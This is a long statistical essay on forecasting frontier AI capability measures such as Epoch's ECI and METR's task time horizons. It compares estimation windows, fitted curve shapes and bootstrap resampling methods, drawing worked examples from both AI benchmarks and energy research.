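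For forecasting only next year's ECI scores, the break matters whatever caused it, because the forecast and the outcome use the same scale. But the cause affects whether the faster pace will last. If new tests produced part of the speedup, another large change in the mix of tests could produce another break without any change in how models improve. A fixed set of tasks avoids that risk, and WeirdML V2 is one of the few with results for enough models. Its straight trend line fits the critics' account and Epoch's explanation about attempts and tools equally well.

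## How much of the past to use and which curve to extend

Suppose the ECI frontier started to rise faster in April 2024. A forecaster in mid-2026 then has nine quarters of data from the new period and four from the old one. Including the old quarters biases the estimate of the current pace, but dropping them makes it noisier because there are fewer observations. The forecaster also has to choose which curve to extend. With so short a record, that choice can change a two-year ECI forecast by tens of points.

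### Bias against noise

The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann analysed the choice of estimation window in 2007. In the simplest case, a series varies around an average that shifts once, by an amount d. There are v₁ observations before the shift and v₂ after it, all with independent noise of variance s². Someone who averages the whole record to estimate the new level makes two errors. The old observations are a share v₁/(v₁+v₂) of the total, so they pull the average away from the new level by that share of d. This is the bias. The noise doesn't cancel completely either, and leaves a variance of s²/(v₁+v₂). The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance:

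avoidable squared error = (v₁/(v₁+v₂))² × d² + s²/(v₁+v₂)

This error is avoidable in that a better estimate would reduce it. The next quarter's own noise adds to it, whichever window is used. Averaging only the new observations removes the bias and leaves s²/v₂.

For the ECI gains, v₁ is 4, v₂ is 9, d is about 3.7 points a quarter, and s², measured from the nine later quarters, is about 2.7. Using all the data gives an error of 1.49 (1.28 from bias and 0.21 from noise), compared with 0.30 using only the later quarters. Because the break date was chosen by looking at the data, 3.7 is probably an overestimate of the shift. Even if the true shift were half as large, the full average would have an error of 0.53, still well above 0.30.

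Setting the two errors equal shows when the old data would help:

d² < s² × (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

For the ECI, this means a shift of less than about 1 point a quarter. The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages, so including old data makes the average less accurate once the true shift exceeds one standard error. The usual 5% test for a break requires an observed shift of more than two standard errors, so a break can fail the test and still be large enough to make the average less accurate.

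The window also matters more for long forecasts, because an error in the estimated pace repeats every quarter, while the noise in separate quarters partly cancels out. Over eight quarters, the noise alone gives a typical error of 4.6 points. Adding the error in the pace raises this to 6.4 points if the pace is estimated from the later quarters, and to 10.8 points if it is estimated from the full record.

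Pesaran and Timmermann also showed that the best window can include some data from before a break, particularly when the break is small or recent. The ECI is an example of how risky a very short window can be. At the end of 2024, the average gain was 5.3 points over the three quarters since the break and 2.4 over all seven quarters on record. The next six quarters averaged 3.3, so the full record gave the closer forecast. The formula would have given an expected error of 0.9 for the three recent quarters and 4.8 for the full record, but two of those three quarters were the exceptional second half of 2024. The mean of the two forecasts, 3.8, would have been closer than either.

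### Weighting the past instead of cutting it off

Down-weighting keeps all the data but counts older observations less. In the most common version, each quarter gets a fixed fraction of the weight of the quarter after it. With a fraction of 0.8, a gain from a year ago counts 41% as much as the latest one, and the four quarters before the ECI break together get only 8% of the total weight. With a smaller fraction, the estimate responds faster to a break but is noisier.

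Another approach is to make a forecast from each of several windows and average the results. The latest quarters appear in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so this is also a form of down-weighting. Its advantage is that the forecaster doesn't have to choose a fraction or date the break. On the ECI gains, the methods give:

| Method | Average gain per quarter | Gain over eight quarters | Avoidable squared error |
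|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 quarters | 2.8 | 22.6 | 1.49 |
| Last 9 quarters | 4.0 | 31.6 | 0.30 |
| Last 4 quarters | 3.6 | 29.0 | 0.67 |
| Weights falling by a factor of 0.8 | 3.6 | 28.5 | 0.43 |
| Mean of the windows from 4 to 13 quarters | 3.5 | 28.0 | 0.38 |

In the last column, the assumed change is a single shift of 3.7 points in April 2024. The window of the last nine quarters is then bound to do best, because it starts exactly at the shift. The mean over windows does almost as well without using the date of the shift.

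In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested how a break in a series affects forecasting methods when nothing else changes. They generated five batches of 300 artificial monthly series, each 144 values long, and made a copy of each series that differed only by one lasting jump of three standard deviations. They then used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions, so any difference in a method's accuracy between the two came from the jump. Seasonal Naive repeats the past year's values. AutoETS is a form of exponential smoothing, which gives older data steadily less weight. NHITS is a neural network, which in this test used only the 18 months before the forecast as input.

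The table shows how much a jump increases each method's error. An error of 1 equals the average error, on the past data, of using the value from a year earlier as the forecast. Without a jump, the three methods had errors of 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72.

| Months from the jump to the start of the forecast | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
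| 18 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |

One month after the jump, every method fails. After six months, AutoETS has nearly recovered, while the two methods with fixed short memories still mix old and new values. The tradeoff is that AutoETS keeps a small error even six years later. A change in the ECI's growth rate is a jump in its quarterly gains, so the result is relevant to the ECI, although the artificial series had 126 months of history and the ECI has thirteen quarters.

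Sprangers and colleagues, who work for the company that develops the software, also tested methods on very short histories of real series from M4, a public collection of 100,000 series. AutoETS's average error was 18% below Seasonal Naive's with 16 quarters of data and 27% below with the full histories. With 16 quarters, the neural network and a method based on decision trees did worse than Seasonal Naive. A record about as long as the ECI's can support a simple weighted average, but probably not a method that has to learn its own rules.

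### What the window does to METR's trend

When METR (2026) released its larger task suite in January, it fitted an exponential trend to three time windows. The two-year growth factors below are 2^(730/d), where d is the doubling time in days. The last column multiplies Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the new suite, 320 minutes, by each factor.

| Data since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Two-year growth, old suite | Two-year growth, new suite | Horizon after two years, new suite |
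|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 13 times | 13 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 21 times | 48 times | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 104 times | 302 times | 1,610 hours |

At 167 working hours a month, the last column ranges from less than two working weeks to almost ten working months. For the new suite's trend since 2023, METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which corresponds to growth of between 23 and 113 times. Growth factors of 13 and 302 both fall outside that range. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024, which produces the highest forecast.

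Two-year growth is very sensitive to small changes in a short doubling time. All three trends predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If the reduction grew evenly from zero in early 2024 to 20% in late 2025, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 93, and the two-year growth factor would fall from 302 to about 230.

Measurement errors also matter more in a short window. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but human experts completed only five, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Suppose these estimates are too high and make the newest models' horizons look twice as long as they are. Since 2019 the horizon has grown roughly 10,000-fold, or 13 doublings, so one false doubling would be about 8% of the measured doublings. Since GPT-4o in 2024 it has grown from about 5 minutes to 320, or six doublings, so one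 false doubling would be about 17%.

Other uncertainties in the human times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for failed attempts and small numbers of testers, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope.

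Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which accounts for over two of the six doublings since GPT-4o. The trend since 2024 may therefore overstate how quickly models will progress on the harder tasks ahead, even if they keep improving at the same underlying rate.

A newer break might shorten the usable record again. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That index covers only Anthropic's models. The public ECI frontier gained an average of 4.2 points per quarter in the three quarters from October 2025, compared with 3.9 in the six quarters before. With this much data, the older quarters are worth keeping unless the true shift exceeds about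 1.2 points per quarter. The observed shift is 0.3, while a 1.9-fold acceleration would be a shift of 3.5. Anthropic hasn't released its newest models, so the change could still reach the public record later.

### Curves that agree about the past

Whether a fitted curve bends up or down can depend on the window. The next table shows the ECI forecast for the second quarter of 2028 from a straight line and a quadratic, a + bt + ct², both fitted by least squares to the quarter-end levels. The starting point in mid-2026 is 162.5.

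| Levels used | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q2 2026 | 185 | 213 |
| Q1 2024 to Q2 2026 | 193 | 177 |

With 2023 included, the quadratic bends upwards to match the flat start, and by mid-2028 it gains more than 7 points a quarter. Without 2023, the fast growth of late 2024 comes near the start of the record, so the quadratic bends downwards. It peaks in 2029 and then falls, which a frontier series cannot do. All four fits explain about 95% or more of the variation in the levels, but nearly any smooth rising curve will do that for a steadily rising series, so a high figure is weak evidence for a curve's shape.

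Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found the same problem in METR's data with a more thorough method. Moss estimated everything together, whereas METR fits a horizon for each model and then a line through the horizons. Each AI model again has one ability value, and tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty by a random amount. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior probability for every unknown quantity and updates it with the data. The result is a range of plausible values, and a 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

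Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic lets that growth accelerate. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling. To compare them, Moss estimated how well each would predict single task results left out of the fit. The scores, which are sums of log probabilities, differed by at most about 6 points, so the data gave little reason to prefer any of the four. The forecasts were very different:

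| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon, mean date | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% credible interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

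The 125-year horizon comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses it as a threshold for AI systems able to take over coding. The linear and quadratic curves give dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and two and a half years apart for the 125-year horizon. Their intervals for the 125-year horizon overlap by less than a year. Each interval assumes its own curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve is right. Moss adds that each interval is too narrow even if its curve is right, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

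An error in the current level has a much smaller effect than the choice of curve. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 14 months. In Moss's results, a model's horizon at 80% success is about ten times shorter if the tasks are selected at random than if each has average difficulty for its length. Switching to random tasks delays the 125-year date by 20 months for the linear curve and 10 for the quadratic, while the two curves' dates are 34 to 44 months apart. People who work with METR dispute the tenfold gap. One statistician's similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's own, whereas Moss's were much shorter than METR's.

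Moss's main analysis uses only models on METR's new suite, which leaves out most of the early record. In a reply, a METR researcher suggested that data back to GPT-2 in 2019 would rule out some of the curve shapes and leave the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss refitted the curves with the older models, the scores differed by at most about 3 points. But the longer record also had a visible kink that no single smooth curve could follow well, and Moss preferred to leave the older models out. A long window has enough range to tell curves apart but includes the kink, while almost any curve fits a window short enough to avoid it.

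Moss's test also differs from forecasting, because the left-out results come from the same models and the same period as the rest. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is closer to forecasting, because it measured errors on later data. If the data don't show which curve is best, a forecaster can include several in a scenario set and choose their weights by judgement. If one of them is a saturating curve, some scenarios never reach a 125-year horizon, so there is no average date for reaching it, but the forecaster can still give the probability of reaching it by a given year.

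### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

The most direct challenge to METR's exponential comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and the two δ values set the timing and steepness. Growth in minutes per day is fastest at the inflection point, where h is half the ceiling. Ge and colleagues estimate that this point fell on 6 June 2025, so growth had already passed its fastest rate. They present the curve as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecast is, rather than as a rigorous forecast.

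On their data the sigmoid fits closely, with a typical error of 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon in minutes. A fit in minutes depends mostly on the latest models. GPT-2's horizon is a few seconds, so a curve could miss it by a factor of ten and add almost no error, while missing GPT-5 by 10% adds an error of 14 minutes. The sigmoid also has three adjustable values, and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both points and call the comparison unfair.

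Another of their results shows how much the fitting method matters. They built a model with two exponential components, one for base ability and one for reasoning. The model reduces to METR's single exponential when the reasoning component is close to zero, so it should be able to fit about as well. Its typical error was 54 minutes, three times that of the single exponential, because they fitted it to individual task results and not to the horizons. The errors are therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

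The old data did show a slowdown. Horizons rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later, a doubling time of about 247 days, slower than METR's long-run trend. In the sigmoid, this slower growth became the approach to a ceiling. METR's values were 94 minutes in April and 109 in July, so half the ceiling must be around 100 minutes and the ceiling around 200.

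Later models have passed that ceiling. In December 2025 METR added Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite, but that result alone wasn't conclusive because its confidence interval began at 110. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the new suite, or 9 in METR's alternative calculation. The new suite gives some models longer horizons and raised GPT-5's by 55%, but dividing the 9 hours by 1.55 still leaves almost 350 minutes. The curve with its midpoint in June 2025 is therefore wrong, though a sigmoid with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint could fit all the data so far.

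METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* argues against sigmoids because their ceilings are nearly impossible to estimate in advance. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. A sigmoid falls below the exponential it started from by the fraction h/γ, where h is its current value and γ is its ceiling. It is therefore 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point. METR's error bars for a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so one model's result could hardly reveal a slowdown before the inflection point. Several models together would show it somewhat earlier. METR takes the lack of visible slowing as a reason to reject the sigmoid, but a sigmoid with a distant ceiling would also show no visible slowing so far.

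The same difficulty affects curves that bend upwards. In a note on the limits of the measure, one of METR's researchers accepts that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI system that could do any task a human can would have an infinite horizon. But there is little data on how fast the doubling time would shrink. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about that rate moves the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

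Ge and colleagues also give a second reason to expect a plateau, and this one doesn't depend on the fit in minutes. They treat the horizon as the product of base ability and reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its parts' growth rates. They prove that the product of several such sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each part passes its midpoint, and levels off after the last one. The curve can look like a single exponential for years. They estimate the midpoints at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

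This version is harder to reject because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then METR's suite could no longer measure the best models well, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. A few months of data can't rule out a plateau, and in Ge and colleagues' model growth can continue if there is another advance as large as reasoning. They leave specialists to judge how likely such an advance is, because its probability can't be estimated from past horizons.

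## Resampling past changes to build scenarios

A fitted curve gives a single value for each future date, but a scenario set also needs fast and slow quarters around that curve. Resampling builds new paths from recorded changes, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume that changes follow a normal distribution or any other shape.

The statistician Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 for a narrower purpose, which was to find out how far an estimate might be from the truth. The nine quarterly ECI gains since April 2024 average 3.96 points. Another nine quarters of the same process would have given a somewhat different average, but nobody can observe them. The bootstrap uses the sample as a substitute for the unknown process:

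1. Draw nine gains at random from the nine, putting each one back before the next draw. One result is 3.1, 3.1, 6.6, 2.0, 4.7, 4.7, 4.6, 2.2, 3.2.
2. Calculate the average of this new sample, here 3.80.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more and measure how much the averages vary.

A typical new sample repeats some quarters and leaves out about a third. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.52, close to the 0.55 the textbook formula gives. *Resampling Methods that Generate Time Series Data* (Wang and Kimbrough, 2025) explains that the basic procedure assumes independent observations from one common distribution. Most time series violate at least one of those conditions, and the versions below differ in how they deal with that.

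### A year made of four past quarters

To build a scenario, the forecaster draws one past gain for each quarter of the forecast and adds the gains in order to the current level. A year of ECI progress takes four draws, so thirteen quarterly gains allow 13⁴ = 28,561 equally likely sequences, few enough to list in full without a simulation.

The average resampled year gains 11.3 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3 and a 90% range of 4.3 to 18.5. If the forecaster draws only from the nine quarters after the 2024 break, the average is 15.8 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1 and a 90% range of 10.7 to 21.0. Adding these averages to the mid-2026 level of 162.5 gives forecasts of 173.8 and 178.3 for mid-2027. The choice of pool changes the forecast by 4.5 points, which is more than one standard deviation in either case.

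Drawing past gains one at a time works only if their order carries no information and each gain is as likely in one quarter as in another. A structural break violates the second condition and makes the spread of the full pool too wide for either period. The difference between the averages before and after the break accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variance among the thirteen gains, so most of the variation in the full pool is not random.

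Drawing quarters one at a time also separates events that occurred together. All three quarters without progress in the data fell during GPT-4's long lead, and there have been none since. Resampling spreads them out, so 65% of the resampled years contain at least one such quarter, but only 0.3% contain four.

### Residuals around a trend

Another version resamples only the deviations from a fitted line. The forecaster fits the line to past levels, records how far each level lies above or below it (the residuals), extends the line, and adds a randomly drawn residual at each future date.

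A straight line fitted to the ten quarter-end ECI levels from the first quarter of 2024 rises 3.8 points a quarter. Its residuals range from −2.0 to +3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Scenarios that add these residuals to the extended line therefore centre on 177.9 a year ahead, with the same standard deviation. Two years ahead the standard deviation is still 1.4, whereas adding up eight quarterly gains drawn from the nine quarters after the first gives a standard deviation of 4.4.

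The gap comes from different assumptions about what happens after a good quarter. If a forecaster resamples gains, a good quarter raises every later level. If the forecaster resamples residuals, the series returns to its trend line immediately, as if a developer that released a strong model early would make a smaller improvement next time. This is partly reasonable, because a delayed release can shift progress from one quarter to the next without changing the total. But a new training method that permanently raises scores should raise the rest of the path.

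Residual resampling assumes that the fitted line is correct and the residuals are interchangeable. The ECI residuals don't look interchangeable, because the first two are negative, the next four positive and the last four negative. Drawing them one at a time removes this pattern. It also produces some paths that are impossible for a frontier series, which cannot fall. Four of the hundred possible pairs of successive residuals make the level fall, by as much as 1.2 points when the largest residual comes just before the smallest.

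When a break lies inside the fitted period, its effect ends up in the residuals. A line fitted to all fourteen levels since the first quarter of 2023 has residuals with a standard deviation of 3.0, about twice as large, and passes 2.5 points below the current frontier. The scenarios then start too low and grow too slowly, and the wider scatter around them hides the problem.

### Blocks of consecutive quarters

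If fast quarters tend to follow fast ones, the forecaster can draw runs of consecutive quarters instead of single quarters. *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations* (Kunsch, 1989) is the standard treatment of this method. The forecaster lists every run of l consecutive observations, draws runs at random with replacement and joins them end to end. This preserves the dependence between quarters within each run but not across the joins.

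Kunsch assumes a stationary series. The result also requires that the block length l grow without limit as the record lengthens, while l divided by the number of observations shrinks towards zero. Blocks must therefore be long enough to contain the dependence and short enough that the record holds many of them. A common rule sets the block length in proportion to the cube root of the record length, so doubling the block length requires eight times as much data. The cube root of 13 is about 2.4, which suggests blocks of two quarters for the ECI.

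Thirteen quarters contain twelve overlapping two-quarter blocks. Two of these blocks are identical pairs of zeros, so only eleven are distinct. Every quarter except the first and last appears in two blocks. A simulated year consists of two blocks, so there are 144 equally likely years. The nine later quarters contain eight blocks, which give only 64 possible years.

| Pool and method | Mean gain in a year | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
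|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 quarters, drawn singly | 11.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 18.5 |
| 13 quarters, two-quarter blocks | 11.5 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 20.5 |
| 9 quarters, drawn singly | 15.8 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 21.0 |
| 9 quarters, two-quarter blocks | 15.9 | 3.3 | 10.6 | 21.0 |

Resampling in blocks changes the results a lot for the full record but almost not at all for the later quarters. In the full record, blocks keep the zeros together, which raises the chance of a completely flat year from 0.3% to 2.8%. The higher figure is questionable because the dependence that the blocks preserve comes mostly from the break between the slow pace of 2023 and the faster pace that followed. The resampled history switches between these two paces every two quarters, which has never happened.

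The percentiles from blocks are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In the post-break version, the 95th percentile depends on how often the 12.7-point block from late 2024 is drawn, and that block appears in 15 of the 64 possible years. Longer blocks would make the percentiles even less reliable. The whole record contains only ten four-quarter blocks, which share quarters unless they start at least a year apart, and resampling them would just mean picking a past year.

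Fixed blocks have a smaller technical flaw. With two-quarter blocks, the first and second quarters of a scenario always come from neighbouring dates, but the second and third do so only by chance. The dependence between successive quarters therefore varies with their position in the scenario, even if the original series was stationary. Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano removed this flaw in 1994 by making the block lengths random. The forecaster starts at a random quarter and, after each quarter, either jumps to a new random quarter with fixed probability p or continues with the next one on record. Blocks average 1/p quarters in length.

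With p = ½, the average block is two quarters long, and one scenario year in eight is an unbroken stretch of the past. The thirteen ECI gains produce scenario years with a mean gain of 11.3 points and a standard deviation of 4.9, between the results for single draws and fixed blocks. Like fixed blocks, the procedure needs a stationary series. It also treats the record as a circle, so a block that reaches June 2026 continues from April 2023. In the ECI data, this places the latest gain, 4.6 points, immediately before the flattest stretch.

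### Block design in energy research

Energy researchers have much longer records and have tried more designs. Wang and Kimbrough wanted many plausible versions of one year of hourly electricity data, to test whether a power system designed for that year would still work in a slightly different year. They rejected ordinary random blocks because solar output, wind and demand follow the seasons, so the series are not stationary. Usaola had earlier simulated Spanish wind power by drawing blocks of a few days and smoothing the joins, where output would otherwise jump. ECI scenarios avoid jumps in level because the forecaster joins gains rather than levels, but the pace can still change abruptly at a join.

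Wang and Kimbrough tested two methods that match patterns and then draw single values rather than joining whole blocks. One, from the hydrologists Lall and Sharma, matches the hours just before the hour to be filled with the most similar stretches elsewhere in the record and takes the value that followed one of them. The other, which they call the symmetric block bootstrap, compares windows centred on each hour and takes the middle value of a similar window. They generated 1,000 artificial years with each method from 2021 data for PJM, a large electricity grid in the eastern United States. The first method sometimes produced solar power at night, while the symmetric one did not.

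The amount of variability depended heavily on the window length and pool size. With five-hour windows and a pool of the 20 most similar ones, the average artificial year had about 25 days on which solar output fell more than 5% below the original. With nine-hour windows and a pool of 100, it had about 89. For wind, the figure rose from about half a day to 15 days. Wang and Kimbrough accept that the amount of variability is partly the analyst's choice. The artificial years were also biased slightly away from extremes, because an unusual hour has few close matches. Average solar output fell from 673 megawatts in the original to 671 with the small pool and 666 with the large one.

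The symmetric method can't extend the ECI into 2027 because it uses what came after each quarter as well as what came before. It produces variations on an existing series, and Wang and Kimbrough say they were not aiming to improve forecasting. The backward-looking method can extend the ECI because it uses only earlier quarters. The last two ECI gains are 3.2 and 4.6, and the three most similar earlier pairs were followed by gains of 3.2, 2.0 and 6.1. All three pairs come from after the 2024 break, so matching picks out the faster period without anyone having to date the break. But the three gains that followed span almost the whole range of gains since the break, so matching adds little beyond picking out that period.

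*Change Point Detection in Nonstationary Sub-Hourly Wind Time Series* (Ariyarathne, Gangammanavar and Sundararajan, 2021) handles breaks more explicitly. It compares the dependence within and between wind-speed series just before and just after each moment, marks the moments where that dependence changes significantly, and simulates new data separately within each segment. The simulated data then have breaks at the same times as the original day. Drawing from the nine ECI quarters after April 2024 applies the same idea with much less data, since each day of wind data had 288 five-minute readings.

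These studies show that resampled series can look realistic, but that is a weaker test of a method than forecast accuracy. The block bootstrap did poorly in Xie's electricity load forecasts.

### Keeping compute and capability together

Many planners need scenarios that cover both compute and capability, because rapid capability growth with flat compute has different consequences from a surge in both. If a forecaster resamples each series separately, the scenarios lose any link between the two series. Suppose compute and capability both grew fast in the same 25% of past quarters, and neither did in the rest. Drawing both changes from the same past quarter makes both fast in 25% of draws, while drawing them separately does so in only about 6%.

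Drawing dates instead of values solves this problem. If the draw lands on the third quarter of 2024, the scenario takes the changes in the ECI, the logarithm of training compute and the logarithm of chip capacity from that quarter. If the draw is a block of consecutive quarters, the scenario takes all three changes from each quarter in the block. Ariyarathne and colleagues likewise treated five wind farms in Oklahoma as one joint series. After they removed trends and daily patterns, the correlations between farms on the day they examined ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Simulating each farm separately would have set all of these correlations to zero.

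Drawing compute and capability changes from the same dates preserves only the connections within a single quarter or block. In the third quarter of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 set the most recent known record for training compute, but GPT-5 took the ECI lead with about an eighth as much, according to the estimates. If more compute raises capability a year later, two-quarter blocks won't preserve that connection, and the record is so short that it contains hardly any blocks long enough to do so.

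Missing data is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI's table gives no training compute for the models that led the ECI in 2026, so the joint record of compute and capability since the break effectively ends with the third quarter of 2025 and contains only six quarters. Carrying the last compute record forward to fill the gap would pair ECI gains of 4.7, 3.2 and 4.6 with zero growth in compute. Scenarios would then show capability rising quickly on constant compute, only because developers stopped publishing their figures. Estimates of chip capacity cover the whole period, so it is a better variable to draw jointly with ECI gains, although it measures the industry's total supply and not the compute used for any one model.

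### Measurement, trend and path

Any forecast of the ECI or METR's time horizon contains three uncertainties that people often merge into one. Measurement uncertainty is about how capable today's models are. Trend uncertainty is about how fast models have been improving on average. Path uncertainty is about chance variation in future quarters, which would remain even if we knew the current level and average pace exactly.

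METR's error bars for a single model show the first kind. METR produces them with a hierarchical bootstrap. The tasks in its suite fall into about 80 families of similar ones, and the procedure for each model is:

1. Draw families at random with replacement.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw from the model's attempts with replacement.
4. Recalculate the weights, which reduce the influence of each task in a large family, and fit the success curve again to get a new horizon.

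The 95% confidence interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these horizons. Drawing task families first, like drawing blocks of quarters, keeps related observations together. A model that passes one task in a family will probably pass similar ones, so treating all the tasks as independent would make the interval too narrow.

On the older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top is eleven times the bottom. That is three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at a doubling time of seven months. One of the researchers behind the measure writes in a METR note that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had few long tasks. If a resample happens to contain the hard tasks that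 Opus 4.5 passed, it contains little evidence of where the model's success rate falls to one half.

An analyst can also fit a new trend line to the horizons from each resample. The spread of the slopes then shows how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so if they all share the same resampled tasks, an easy selection lengthens all their horizons together and barely changes the slope. METR notes that comparisons between models are for this reason somewhat more precise than the individual error bars suggest. Drawing separate tasks for each model, as METR does for its published intervals, would exaggerate the trend's uncertainty.

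A bootstrap captures only the uncertainty in what it resamples, so METR's intervals leave out errors in its estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. To gauge the effect of these errors, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. On the newer suite, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers any reduction from zero to 60% possible.

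The ordinary bootstrap can also fail for some types of fitted curve. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an unreviewed reanalysis of METR's data, Gulyas (2026) replaced the smooth success curve with a falling step function. Estimates of such step functions converge more slowly as data accumulates, and full-size resamples give misleading intervals even with unlimited data. Gulyas therefore draws samples of n^(2/3) observations instead of n, which would be about 38 for a dataset of 230. The two curves gave similar doubling times for the 50% horizon, 121 days for the smooth curve and 130 for the step function.

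To describe the next model, a forecaster has to add path uncertainty to these resamples. Its share of the total uncertainty depends on the forecast horizon. The following table gives rough standard deviations for the ECI, using the nine later quarters. The measurement row comes from Epoch AI's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5.

| Source of uncertainty | After 4 quarters | After 8 quarters |
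|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the current level | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Average pace | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Future path | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |

As the forecast gets longer, the measurement error stays the same, the error in the average pace grows in proportion to the number of quarters h, and the error from independent quarterly noise grows only with √h. If s is the noise in one quarter and the pace is estimated from n quarters, the pace error is h × s/√n and the error from quarterly noise is √h × s. These are equal when h = n, so the pace error is larger for any forecast longer than the period used to estimate the pace. Adding all three rows would count some noise twice, because errors in the scores have already made the recorded gains more uneven.

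Simple resampling of four gains covers only the last row because it treats the pool's average as exact. To include uncertainty about the pace, the forecaster can resample twice for each scenario, first drawing nine gains to make a new pool and then drawing the scenario from that pool. This raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 3.6 points after one year and from 4.4 to 5.8 points after two.

Epoch AI's prediction interval for the ECI at the end of 2026, which combines measurement, trend and scatter, runs from 166.2 to 176.3. Simple resampling, drawing two quarters from the nine, puts the frontier between 167.6 and 173.8, an interval about 40% narrower. However, Epoch's scatter doesn't accumulate over time, as in the residual method. Its interval widens only from 8 points in June 2026 to 10 at the end of the year, because the refitted lines have different slopes.

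### The argument for resampling

The case for reading probabilities off a set of resampled ECI years depends on four premises:

1. The recorded gains are comparable measurements of real progress.
2. Past gains are interchangeable, so that any of them could have come in any quarter.
3. If gains do depend on each other, the dependence is no longer than a block.
4. Future gains will come from the same pool.

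The gains are reasonably comparable, although the last one mixes two editions of Epoch AI's table. Replacing 4.6 with 3.9 or 3.4 only lowers the average gain in a post-break year from 15.8 points to 15.5 or 15.3. The early gains are less certain. In the September edition, GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 and Claude 3 Opus's from 122.1 to 128.9, so it is hard to tell whether the frontier rose at all between the two models.

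The 2024 break, which also appears in Epoch AI's longer history, means that the thirteen quarters in the full record aren't interchangeable. Drawing from all of them as if their dates didn't matter would therefore be a mistake.

The nine later quarters look more interchangeable, but their two largest gains, 6.6 and 6.1, came in consecutive quarters and coincided with the first reasoning models. The two largest of nine values would be adjacent 22% of the time by chance, so the numbers alone don't rule out interchangeability. If both gains came from one rare advance, though, resampling greatly overstates how often such advances occur, because at least one of the two gains appears in 63% of the resampled years.

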